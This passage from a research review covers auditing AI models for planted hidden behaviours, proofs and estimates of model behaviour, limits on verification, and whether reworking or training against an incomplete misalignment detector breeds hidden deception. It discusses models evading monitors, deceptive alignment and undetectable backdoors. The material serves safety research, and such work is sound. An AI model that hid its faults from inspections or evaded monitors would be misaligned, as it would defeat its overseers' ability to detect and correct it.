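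One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Using it, an investigator identified the quirk in 41.1% of attempts on the planted models but only 16.3% on the copies. The success rate averaged 10.8% on the realistic version. It was even lower, at 6.0%, on copies of models that had learned the quirk from pairs of better and worse answers. These copies also cost far less to make than the realistic version. A benchmark that used only one method of making the models could therefore make the same tool look several times better or worse.

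Mixing unrelated text into the specialised data did not reliably make a quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, it lowered success in two, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The tools did best when they could compare a model with a planted quirk to the original, but developers of a new frontier model often have no suitable original. The models had only about a billion parameters, so larger ones could behave differently.

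These results suggest that planted properties are too easy to find, but careless planting can also hide them. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue that a good model organism should show the planted behaviour, keep its general abilities, and produce natural-looking text and activations. They retested 19 models with the quirks that Szablewski and colleagues had used. The logit lens tended to reveal a quirk better in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). The original Pando models' chat quality was also only 86% of the unmodified model's. When researchers retrained them, the logit lens improved most on the models that regained the most ability. The logit lens's poor results in Pando may therefore be partly due to damaged models.

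To limit the damage, Wang, Bau and Wallace recommend training on pairs of better and worse answers, then blending the result with the original model:

W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

Here W₀ is the original set of weights, W₁ is the set with the planted behaviour, and q is between 0 and 1. A lower q keeps the model closer to the original but weakens the behaviour, so researchers look for a value that keeps the model close enough without weakening the behaviour too much. They should also check that the behaviour disappears when its trigger is absent. Szablewski and colleagues add that a benchmark should use several planting methods and base models, and compare only models that show the behaviour equally often.

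Researchers can also test tools on behaviour that nobody planted. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) had an AI investigator search models' responses to real users for anything unexpected, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function that produces random numbers. When the investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the misleading names had apparently caused it.

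The researchers then asked other AI agents to predict whether a given edit would change a model's behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in ordinary language had all helped with planted behaviours in earlier auditing games. In this test, none of them improved on predictions made from reading the conversation alone. Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools often picked up both the cause and the behaviour but almost never the connection between them. The tools may still be useful for auditing, because predicting the effect of an edit is a different task from finding a hidden aim, and the agents weren't allowed to alter the activations. A collection of natural behaviours can't replace planted ones for measuring misses, because nobody knows how many natural behaviours the investigator overlooked.

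## Proving a bound, and what proof cannot reach

Planted properties test a search only on cases that somebody thought to plant. A proof covers every input within its scope, including those that nobody has tried. The proofs about circuits in small image classifiers covered only slight variations on a few chosen images. Proving something about all of a model's inputs takes far more work. The obvious method is to run the model on every input, which is feasible only for the smallest models. Understanding how a model works can make the proof shorter.

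### Shortening a proof by understanding the model

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on the task of outputting the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, which is small enough to check exhaustively. They trained 151 transformers from different random starting points. Each had one attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 weights. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of inputs.

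There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Running a model on all of them gives its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the model works. But each extra number in the list multiplies the work by 64, so a list of ten would take about 10¹⁸ runs.

The researchers therefore worked out how the models do the task. The attention head attends most to the largest number and copies what it attends to into the answer. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Given the numbers 60, 63, 62 and 5, the head puts about 76% of its attention on 63, 22% on 62 and 2% on 60. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

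Knowing this makes most of the enumeration unnecessary. The head's output is a weighted mixture of what it copies from each position, and Gross and colleagues proved that a model of this design gets an input right if it gets a set of simpler inputs right. Each simpler input contains only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. For [20, 63, 41, 5], the simpler inputs include [20, 63, 20, 5] and [41, 63, 41, 5]. Their number grows with the cube of the vocabulary size but only in proportion to the length of the list. For lists of ten numbers, there would be at most a few million to check.

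An even shorter proof uses the fact that attention rises steadily with the size of a number. It groups all the numbers well below the largest and assumes the worst case for the group.

| Proof | Work | Accuracy proven (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 16.8 million runs of the model | 99.92% |
| Cubic | About 34 million arithmetic operations | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | About 2 million operations | 70.2% |
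| Sub-cubic, without a correction for shared inputs | About 2 million operations | 34.9% |

The correction in the last row addresses a common reason that proven bounds are weaker than they need to be. Suppose two parts of a calculation depend on the same number y, which lies between 0 and 10. One part contributes y and the other contributes 10 − y, so the sum is always 10. Taking the lowest value of each part separately gives 0 both times, which proves only that the sum is at least 0. Gross and colleagues moved the average effect of the shared number from one part to the other before taking the worst case, which doubled the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

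### Why a gap loosens the bound

All four bounds are valid, including the poor ones. Each proof consists of a program that computes a number from a model's weights, and a mathematical argument that

computed number ≤ real accuracy, for every model of this design.

Gross and colleagues use their account of the mechanism to choose which shortcuts to build into the program, but the argument does not depend on that account being right. They give the unexplained parts of a model whatever values would hurt accuracy most, rather than replacing them with averages. If they had been wrong to think that order hardly matters, the program would still have used the worst order in each case, counted more cases as failures and returned a lower number. A gap in understanding therefore makes the bound looser but can't make it false, although a mistake in the mathematical argument or the program could.

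The tightness of a bound is also evidence about the explanation behind it. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade explanations obtained by other methods, on the grounds that more accurate explanations give tighter bounds and better proofs are shorter. The experiment offers some support for this. Its shortest proofs treat attention as following a single pattern, based on the size of the number. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds in models where that pattern was more dominant, but this explained only 41% of the variation even in the clearest case.

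The main obstacle was small errors with no apparent pattern. Simplifying the attention calculation as a whole introduced little error. Simplifying each of the matrices that go into it takes less computation, but the researchers then had to assume the worst about how the separate errors combine. The resulting limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof certified almost nothing.

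Suppose a hundred unexplained terms each shift a score by 0.1, up or down, and the right answer leads by 5. The terms could all push against the right answer, for a total shift of 10, so a proof has to count the answer as wrong. If their directions were random and independent, the chance of a shift of 5 or more against the right answer would be about 3 in 10 million. Gross and colleagues suspect that many networks have no short, readable explanation of why such errors don't build up. Deep networks also have many more places where errors can build up.

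Even the cubic proof falls far short of showing that a model makes no errors. With a proven accuracy of 95.3%, a model could still be wrong on about 787,000 inputs, while a typical model is wrong on about 13,000. The method would also work for a safety property if someone could define the forbidden outputs mathematically, but ruling them out entirely would require a bound of exactly 100%.

### Heuristic arguments

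One response is to stop assuming the worst case. The Alignment Research Center's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) describes the center's aim as combining interpretability with formal verification, using mathematical explanations instead of ones in ordinary language. The center funded the work on compact proofs, but its own researchers are looking for heuristic arguments, which produce a best estimate that can change when someone points out a missing consideration.

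*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) defined an estimator that works this way. The presumption is that quantities are unrelated unless there is an argument that they are related. Applying it to the hundred small errors gives the estimate of 3 in 10 million.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) shows what such reasoning could do for safety. Suppose a detector classifies an output as catastrophic only when three conditions all hold, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

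10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸.

Estimating this by running the model on random inputs would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Estimating each condition separately and multiplying takes about 3 million.

But if the three conditions always occur together, the real probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A missing argument can therefore make a heuristic estimate falsely reassuring, whereas a gap in a compact proof only makes the bound less useful.

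Much therefore depends on finding the right arguments. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) acknowledges that this is in general as hard as finding proofs. The hope is that neural networks are a special case because gradient descent builds them step by step, and a second process could build the explanation alongside. If that took as long as training, it would double the compute required, which the Alignment Research Center considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe. People might not be able to read the explanation, which could be as large and obscure as the network. An algorithm would use it to calculate the estimate.

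The center's researchers call an estimate mechanistic if it follows from the structure of the network instead of generalising from examples. Suppose a network takes 20 yes-or-no inputs, and a crude analysis suggests an average output of 0. Someone runs it on a hundred of the 2²⁰ possible input combinations and gets 1 every time. Sampling would suggest an average close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would rise only to 100/2²⁰, or about 0.0001, because it would count only the hundred known cases until somebody supplied a structural reason why the other combinations should behave the same way.

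Their central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that given a suitable explanation of a network, a mechanistic method can always estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does with the same amount of computing. This has not been proven in general.

### Surprise accounting

An estimate can also be right by luck. The center's researchers count bits of surprise to measure how much of a model's behaviour an explanation leaves unexplained. A result that had a 1 in 2ᵇ chance of happening counts as b bits, so correctly calling a coin flip counts as one bit.

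total surprise = surprise in the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The first term counts every check in the explanation that could have come out differently. The second measures how unlikely the model's actual performance would seem to someone who knew only the explanation. Training is a search through possible weights, and it can also be measured in bits, since picking one candidate out of 2ᵇ takes b bits of selection. The researchers count a model as fully understood if the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection used to train it.

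The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) applies this to a network with ten weights. The network reads two numbers and reports the position of the second-largest (here, the smaller), and it is wrong about once in 13,000 tries. Its output is a piecewise linear function, with a different linear formula in each of six regions. *AlgZoo* checks the regions one at a time.

| Check | Bits |
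|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of four weights is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 |
| Which of two coefficients is larger, in four regions | 4 |
| That two coefficients agree to about 1 part in 2,048, in two regions | 22 |
| Surprise that remains | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

The researchers judge that 40 bits plausibly matches the selection in training, though they did not measure that selection directly. The count also depends on the baseline chosen. A sign counts as one bit only if both signs were equally likely beforehand, and the right baseline for a large network is less obvious.

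Checking every region of a deeper network would not count as understanding it. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the surprise would soon exceed the number of bits needed to write down the weights. As with the brute-force proof, a long enough list of checks can confirm what a model does without explaining it.

A network with 32 weights, which finds the second-largest of three numbers, needed a cleverer analysis that exploited approximate symmetries. The researchers think they more or less understand it. They don't yet understand the next one they studied closely, which has 432 weights and finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. They worked out five of its 16 neurons, which track quantities such as the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Most of the other 11 have too many strong connections to separate. The researchers built their own network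 for the task, with 22 neurons and 99% accuracy, but couldn't match most of the trained neurons to it. They would consider it a major breakthrough if a mechanistic estimate for this model equalled random sampling.

The transformers that output the largest of four numbers had about 19 times as many weights, so size is a poor guide to difficulty. Each of those models had one attention head that did much the same thing for all 64 numbers. Gross and colleagues also needed only a valid lower bound, which can be loose, while a mechanistic estimate has to come close to the true value.

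### Estimating the probability of rare outputs

The center's main practical goal is to estimate how often a model will do something very rare, rather than to understand the model fully. Sampling is bad at this. If an output has a probability of one in a billion, someone who runs the model 65,536 times will almost certainly never see it, and will estimate its probability as zero, just as they would for an output that never occurs.

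Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested alternatives on trained transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words, and ran each model on about 4.3 billion examples of each kind to measure how often it chose particular next tokens. They then picked tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method 65,536 model runs.

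**Importance sampling** tests a rare event more often than it occurs, then reweights the results to correct for this. Suppose a model gives a certain answer only when the prompt contains a word that appears in one in a million prompts. A researcher can put the word into half of the test prompts and give each run that produces the answer a weight of 0.000001/0.5 = 0.000002. Half of the runs produce the answer, so the weighted average is one in a million, which is the correct rate. The method fails when nobody can find inputs that trigger the behaviour.

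**Activation extrapolation** avoids that search. In one version, the researchers record the final activations from their 65,536 runs and split each into two uncorrelated parts. They combine every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial activations, and count how many would produce the rare token. This treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

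Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better overall. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it might work when nobody can find a triggering input, which is the case that worries an inspector most.

Their comparison made some methods look better than they are. Many estimates were exactly zero, which their scoring formula could not handle, so they adjusted each method's outputs using the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in real use. They propose a score that can handle zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

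They also tried a method that approaches the rare event in stages. Each stage keeps the activations closest to producing the target token, records what share they are, and makes new variations on them for the next stage. Nine stages that each keep a tenth give a probability of 10⁻⁹. When over- and underestimates counted about equally, this method beat extrapolation on the one- and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more heavily, extrapolation could do better, because its estimates tend to be too high. A safety inspector would usually rather overestimate the probability than underestimate it, and so may prefer extrapolation even where it is less accurate.

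The center's most complete mechanistic result applies to untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of an MLP with random weights without running it on any inputs. They describe the activations at each layer by statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are averages, second-order cumulants are variances and covariances, and higher-order cumulants measure departures from a bell curve. Starting from the known cumulants of the input, they calculate those of each layer in turn, and the average at the last layer is the estimate. They can calculate the effect of multiplying by the weights exactly, but they have to approximate the effect of the ReLU.

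For layers 256 neurons wide, the best versions reduced the average squared error by these factors, compared with sampling that used the same number of arithmetic operations:

| Hidden layers | Improvement over sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times |
| 8 | Worse than sampling once the method tracks fourth-order cumulants |

The method did especially well on rare events. In four-layer networks, with a budget equivalent to 5,695 samples, its typical error stayed below 30% for probabilities around 1 in 570,000. With the same budget, sampling is worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than 1 in 5,695.

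These four-layer networks have about 330,000 weights, but random weights contain no learned structure for an explanation to capture. Wu and colleagues expect that a trained network would have to be divided into a structured part and a random part, probably using a record of its training. They also assume inputs from a simple mathematical distribution, and extending the method to real data is an open problem. In 2025, researchers at the Alignment Research Center reported substantial but incomplete progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer is trained. The center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* calls the 2026 result an early step. The result is an advance in estimation, but an inspector can't yet use it on a language model.

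### What Rice's theorem rules out

Better methods might tighten these bounds and estimates, but people sometimes argue that certifying an AI system is impossible in principle. They often cite Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether what the program computes has a given property, unless the property holds for all programs or for none.

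Suppose a checker could always tell safe programs from unsafe ones, and count a program that runs forever without doing anything as safe. Take any program P, and write a new program that runs P first and then does something unsafe. The new program is unsafe exactly when P eventually stops, so the checker could tell whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so no such checker exists. If running forever counts as unsafe, the same argument works with a safe action at the end.

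The theorem concerns a single checker that must be right about every program, so it doesn't stop anyone from proving that one particular program is safe. It also applies only when programs have no fixed limit on memory or running time. A language model with fixed weights, a limited context window and finite precision accepts only a finite number of prompts, so in principle somebody could try them all, as Gross and colleagues did with 16.8 million inputs. Even *No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint that argues for impossibility, accepts that such models fall outside the theorem.

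This is little help in practice, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 10,000 tokens, far too many to check. The argument also assumes that the model has these limits, and a model that can keep unlimited notes in an outside database may not.

Absence claims about a model's internals can also avoid the limit set by Rice's theorem, which covers what a program computes and not how it is built. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, notes that an algorithm can check whether a program's description has at most 100 states. Whether a set of weights contains a precisely defined kind of circuit is also a question about structure. But the inspector must then show that models without this circuit behave safely, which is again a question about behaviour.

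For a fixed network, the obstacle is time. Agarwal relies on a 2017 result by Katz and colleagues that checking simple linear conditions on a ReLU network is NP-complete, even when the inputs are bounded. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no method is fast on every such network. For any given set of ReLUs that output zero, the network is linear and easy to analyse, but a hundred ReLUs allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) such sets.

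Finding the smallest faithful circuit is at least as hard, in the worst case, as checking the kind of condition Katz and colleagues studied. A circuit with no parts, which always outputs zero, is faithful to a network over a region of inputs only if the network's output stays close to zero throughout that region, and this is a condition of that kind. A method that quickly found the smallest faithful circuit in any network would therefore quickly show whether the empty circuit was faithful, which is hard to determine in general. Individual networks can still be easier than the worst case, which is why the proofs of faithfulness for small image classifiers took only minutes.

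Some networks are hard by design: under standard cryptographic assumptions, certain hidden behaviours are provably undetectable by any efficient inspection.

### Soundness, completeness and tractability

Both 2026 preprints combine results like these into a trilemma. They consider three things one might want from a procedure that certifies models:

- Soundness: it never certifies an unsafe model.
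- Completeness: it certifies every safe model, so it is fully general.
- Tractability: its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

Agarwal argues that a verification method can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed, but not all three. A method that certifies every model is complete and fast, but unsound because it also certifies unsafe models. Some solvers are sound and complete for simple conditions on networks with bounded inputs, but can take exponentially long. Faster tools that calculate limits on a network's output are sound but incomplete, because they fail to certify many safe models.

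The argument from NP-completeness supports the trilemma if P ≠ NP and the procedure has to handle every ReLU network. But it covers only properties that are hard to check over a whole range of inputs, so Agarwal goes too far in extending it to any non-trivial alignment property. For example, whether a network outputs 1 on a particular input is a non-trivial property, but running the network once settles it.

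Agarwal also argues that a fast procedure can try only some inputs, and a safe and an unsafe model might give the same outputs on all of those. In the example, a model with one weight θ outputs 1 whenever its input x is greater than θ, and it counts as safe if θ is at most 0.05. Models with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 give the same output unless x lies between those values, so tests outside that range can't distinguish them.

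This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't apply to an inspector who can read the weights. Agarwal defines a verification procedure as one that receives the model itself, but in the proof the procedure can only submit inputs. Anyone who can open the model file can see whether θ is 0.04 or 0.06. Even without the weights, one test at x = 0.05 separates the safe models from the unsafe ones, except in the borderline case of θ = 0.05. Agarwal avoids this in the formal lower bound by choosing the safety limit after fixing the test inputs, whereas a real inspector knows the limit beforehand.

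Gumbau Mezquita applies Rice's theorem to unbounded systems and Trakhtenbrot's theorem to finite ones. Under Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true of every finite structure. He accepts that a single fixed finite structure is decidable, though checking it may take too long. The theorem therefore rules out a certificate that covers every finite system at once, but a developer needs one for the specific system they are about to release.

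His strongest case concerns systems that rewrite themselves. He proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system that is safe now will still be safe after its next change. Developers can respond by inspecting each new version before it runs. That works only if the system can't bypass the inspection when it changes itself, and each new version could still be too hard to check.

### Models built to be checked

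The most practical response to the trilemma is to give up completeness and accept a procedure that fails to recognise some safe models. A developer needs only one good model that the procedure can certify, and they can design the model with that in mind. Programmers already accept this trade. Many programming languages come with a checker that rejects some correct programs because it can't confirm that they are correct, and programmers rewrite them in a form it can check.

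Gumbau Mezquita attributes a version of this reply to Melo and colleagues, who argued in 2025 for restricting AI systems to finite designs that are guaranteed to halt. He objects that such a guarantee covers only a fixed system, not what it may later turn itself into. His objection is a reason to forbid unsupervised self-modification, but it doesn't weaken the case for checkable designs. The theorems don't establish that every capable model must be hard to verify.

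They don't establish that a checkable one exists either. Gross and colleagues' proofs are sound and fast, but one of the short ones certified an accuracy of at least 0.0003% for models that were right 99.92% of the time. A sound procedure like that is of no use if it rejects every model worth deploying. Researchers have trained small models to be easier to interpret, but nobody has yet certified a frontier language model this way.

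Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification but thinks, in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, that many papers on it claim substantially too much. A proof covers only the property somebody wrote down, which is one reason for caution. "Outputs the largest of four numbers" can be written in one line of mathematics, but nobody has a comparable definition of misleading a user.

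## Choosing among models with an incomplete inspection

Nobody can yet prove that a frontier language model lacks a dangerous property, so developers have to rely on inspections that miss things. When an inspection finds a fault, they will probably change something and inspect again. Researchers disagree about how much a clean result still means after several rounds of this.

### Wentworth's case against any pressure

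John Wentworth, who proposed the terms "partial" and "comprehensive" interpretability, thinks it means very little. His argument has four steps:

1. For alignment, an interpretability method is valuable mostly because it can guarantee that nothing was missed. Finding things is worth much less.
2. A method that checks only part of a model can't bear any optimisation pressure, which is any process that favours models for passing an inspection.
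3. People apply such pressure themselves when they try one design after another until they reach one with no visible problem.
4. Partial interpretability therefore does little to make alignment easier, and is useful mainly if it leads to a comprehensive method.

A design can pass a partial inspection because it has no fault, or because its fault is in a part the inspection doesn't cover. Anything that rewards passing favours both kinds of design. Wentworth includes human choices in step 3, which extends the argument to developers who never train a model on a detector's output.

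In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth illustrates the problem with a software executive who pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the software fails silently and customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth says that this can happen without anyone consciously hiding anything, because the incentive rewards any change that leads to fewer messages. He accepts that such a scheme may fix some problems at first, but worries that the remaining ones become harder to see, so people can't fix them.

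Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a related point in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argued that developers who optimise against a detector of unaligned thoughts select partly for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

Yudkowsky did not say how large each part is. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records the reactions of eight team members to his essay. One called his argument on this point important. Another mostly agreed but found it misleading, because it suggests that developers will definitely get the deceptive model when it is unclear whether they will get that or an aligned one. A third wasn't sure how much it matters in practice.

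### Discarding the designs that fail

How much an incomplete inspection matters depends partly on what developers do with a design that fails. Suppose a detector catches 90% of bad designs and never flags a good one. If 200 of 1,000 designs are bad, the detector flags 180 of them, and the developers discard those. The other 20 bad designs pass along with the 800 good ones, so 2.4% of the designs that pass are bad. If 990 of the 1,000 designs are bad, 99 bad designs and 10 good ones pass, so 91% of the designs that pass are bad.

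The detector is equally informative in both cases. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* uses a form of Bayes' rule that makes this clear:

odds of good to bad after a pass = (share of good designs that pass / share of bad designs that pass) × odds before

Here the ratio in brackets is 1/0.1, or 10. A pass turns odds of 4 to 1 into 40 to 1, which is very reassuring, but it turns odds of 1 to 99 into only 10 to 99, which is still too low to be reassuring.

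Matt MacDermott argues in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) that selecting models with a test differs in kind from training them on it. In his example, only 10% of a developer's ideas produce an aligned model, and a test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The developer trains a model, tests it once training ends, and starts again with another random idea if it fails. A model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Discarding failures counts as optimisation pressure by Wentworth's definition, but in this calculation it doesn't make the detector worse.

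If the developer instead trained each model to pass, MacDermott expects the chance would stay at about 10%. He assumes that a small change to the weights is enough to turn a misaligned model that fails into a misaligned model that passes, so training would probably make that change.

He compares this to two people who each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first to succeed probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so anyone passing can look up the translation before reaching him.

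Real developers are somewhere between Alice and Bob. MacDermott acknowledges that they use earlier scores to decide what to try next, so they may end up with a model that does well on the test and little else. He says experience in machine learning shows that this is much less of a problem than it is with training. But that experience comes largely from systems such as image classifiers, which have no aims to conceal.

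He also concedes that selection achieves little if aligned models are very rare and the test is poor. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

### What earlier failures reveal

MacDermott's 50% stays the same no matter how many models failed first, because he takes the share of good ideas as known and treats each attempt as independent. "When is it better to train on the alignment proxy" objects that a developer's ideas come from one research community, perhaps from the same few people, and that the ideas all depend on how hard alignment is. Each failure is therefore evidence that the remaining ideas are bad too.

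This can make a large difference. Suppose the developers think there is a 50% chance that 20% of their designs are bad and a 50% chance that 99% are. They use the detector that catches 90% of bad designs, and try designs until one passes.

| Failures before the first pass | Chance that the passing design is bad |
|---|---|
| 0 | 13% |
| 1 | 38% |
| 2 | 70% |
| 3 | 86% |

The detector and the designs are the same in every row. Three consecutive failures would be very unusual if only 20% of designs were bad, so after the third, it is almost certain that 99% are. The fourth design's clean result is evidence in its favour, but the three failures are much stronger evidence that designs of this sort are bad. A regulator who sees only the final report can't tell the first row from the last.

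This partly supports Wentworth, since someone who keeps trying until a design passes can easily end up with one that is probably bad. But developers who count their attempts can allow for this, and they can also learn from which ideas failed. "When is it better to train on the alignment proxy" recommends using a good test and retries mainly to find out which training ideas to drop, rather than to draw from the same list again.

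Discarding designs is also expensive. If 99% are bad, developers need about nine attempts for each design that passes, and a hundred for each one that is actually good. "When is it better to train on the alignment proxy" describes a scenario in which training runs cost $10 billion each and an organisation might throw away several before abandoning the approach. Developers will consider repairing an existing design long before they reach a hundred runs.

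### Reworking designs until they pass

In the earlier example of 1,000 designs, 200 of them bad, the developers could instead rework each of the 180 flagged designs until it passes. If three-quarters of the reworks remove the fault and the rest hide it, 135 of the designs become good and 45 stay bad. With the 20 that the detector missed at the start, 65 designs are bad, or 6.5%. If every rework hides the fault, all 200 are still bad, as they would be without the inspection. The developers may even be worse off, because they now have a clean result for every design, including the bad ones.

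| Treatment of flagged designs | Bad at the end, starting from 20% | Bad at the end, starting from 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Discard them | 2.4% | 91% |
| Rework them, and a quarter of reworks hide the fault | 6.5% | 32% |
| Rework them, and three quarters hide it | 15.5% | 77% |
| Rework them, and all hide it | 20% | 99% |

Discarding is the safer choice when good designs are common, but reworking can do far better when they are rare, because it turns bad designs into good ones instead of relying on a fresh start to produce one. Reworking is better if the share of reworks that hide the fault is lower than the share of bad designs among those that pass after a fresh start. This threshold is 2.4% in the first column and 91% in the second.

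The 32% figure is probably too optimistic. If 99 designs in 100 are bad, the developers don't know how to make a good one, so they are unlikely to fix three faults in four.

Repeated attempts also increase the number of hidden faults. Suppose that each attempt has a 3% chance of removing the fault and a 1% chance of hiding it, and that the design otherwise keeps failing. Developers who continue until every design passes will still hide a quarter of the faults, because the share hidden depends only on the ratio between the two chances. If they allow one attempt per design and discard those that still fail, 2.6% of the designs that pass are bad, compared with 6.5% if they continue until every design passes.

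Whether reworking a model fixes a fault or only hides it depends largely on whether the developers know the cause. Wentworth thinks one of the most likely failures is that an organisation sees a problem in advance, tries to train it away without addressing the cause, and makes it harder to notice. A small example is the model that described some loan applicants more harshly instead of mentioning their nationality.

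Some faults may have no single location to repair. *Deep Deceptiveness* describes an AI system that learns general ways of thinking, none of which looks deceptive on its own. Together they can produce deception if deceiving people helps the system achieve its goal. Removing one combination that a detector recognises would leave the system able to form others.

Reworking also makes the detector's earlier test results out of date. The detector caught 90% of bad designs at the start, but it catches none of the 65 that remain, because all of them have already passed it. Developers who still relied on the 90% figure would expect about 2.4% of their designs to be bad, when the real share is 6.5%. Running the same detector again wouldn't reveal the mistake, since repaired designs and designs with hidden faults both pass.

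### Faults that every inspection misses

A second inspection can separate the two, provided the developers did not use it to guide the reworking. Suppose they run another detector on the 1,000 reworked designs, and it also catches 90% of bad designs, including those with faults hidden from the first. It catches between 58 and 59 of the 65 bad ones on average. After they discard these, about 0.7% of the rest are bad. They can also use the number flagged to estimate how often their reworks hid faults.

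Several detectors can make up for a shortage of good designs. MacDermott suggests that a few decent, independent detectors could do as well as one very good one. If 99% of designs are bad and developers discard every design that any detector flags, 91% of the remaining designs are bad with one detector, 50% with two, and 9% with three.

These figures depend on the detectors missing different things. A second or third detector adds nothing if it misses exactly the same faults as the first. For example, two probes that read the same layer both miss anything the model computes elsewhere, and two auditors who overlook the same question both miss the faults it would have revealed.

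Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but caused harm that was not obvious and took a long time to appear. A laboratory test would have had to be large and run for decades to reveal the harm, so more short tests would not have helped. An engineer who kept changing the recipe until it passed the short tests could have gone on selling poisonous petrol indefinitely.

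A test can also make the choice worse if good designs fail it more often than bad ones. "When is it better to train on the alignment proxy" gives the example of rewarding models for confessing to few mistakes. A mostly aligned model with some minor faults might admit to them, while a misaligned one could admit nothing. Suppose that 20% of designs are bad, and that 90% of the bad designs pass the test but only half of the good ones do. Then 31% of the designs that pass are bad, so the developers would do better to pick a design at random.

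### When the rule is too strong

Wentworth's claim that finding faults is worth much less than guaranteeing their absence is also open to question. Yudkowsky supports the claim, arguing in MIRI's essay that discovering that a fairly capable system is planning to kill people doesn't tell anyone how to build a more capable one that isn't. One of the DeepMind researchers mostly agreed, but replied that conclusive evidence of such a plan in an existing prototype would completely change the debate about AI risk, inside and outside the companies. A single true discovery would be enough to provide that warning, even if the inspection missed a great deal.

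In *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research is less confident that evidence from a model's internals would persuade people to take expensive action. But it suggests that researchers could still use an imperfect detector to study ways of preventing or removing misalignment, by iterating against it. The more robust the detector, the more useful this would be.

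Wentworth's rule would forbid that. Judging by the arithmetic, it can work if researchers have some other way to check whether a fault is gone. With a planted property, they can often test for the behaviour directly and measure how many of their reworks fix the fault and how many only hide it. The result might not carry over to deceptive alignment, but it would replace a guess with a measurement. The DeepMind researchers also suggested investigating how much selection against interpretability occurs in practice as systems become more capable.

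Another objection to Wentworth is that organisations routinely reward people for hiding problems, and humanity has survived. He replies that important problems often become public only after a disaster, and that humanity has survived these disasters because it is hard to wipe out with twentieth-century capabilities. His reply is a good reason to demand a lower risk from a very powerful AI system than from ordinary software, but it does not show that an incomplete inspection fails to lower the risk.

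"No pressure at all" is close to correct when nearly every design is bad and the detectors share their blind spots. The same is true when developers keep reworking a design without understanding the fault and have no separate way to check the result. Wentworth cares most about these situations. He thinks people will probably survive anyway if trial and error is enough to align AI, so researchers should concentrate on the cases where it isn't.

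The rule is too strong as advice for a developer who doesn't know which case they are in. If only 20% of designs are bad and the developer starts afresh after each failure, a detector that misses one bad design in ten cuts the risk of choosing a bad one to 2.4%. Even when 99% are bad, discarding the failures lowers the risk a little. Reworking a failed design deserves much more suspicion, especially when the only evidence that it worked is that the same detector no longer raises an alarm.

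## Training a model against an incomplete inspection

A developer reworking designs by hand might try a few dozen, while a training algorithm can score more than a hundred thousand responses and adjust the weights after every batch. If the reward depends on an inspection's verdict, any bad behaviour the inspection misses gets far more chances to spread, so Wentworth's objection to optimisation pressure is strongest here. Experiments have shown that models trained against a monitor can learn to evade it, though they don't always do so. The outcome depends on how much the inspection misses and how strongly training optimises against it, and one can calculate the trade-off under some simplifying assumptions.

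### How training multiplies the misses

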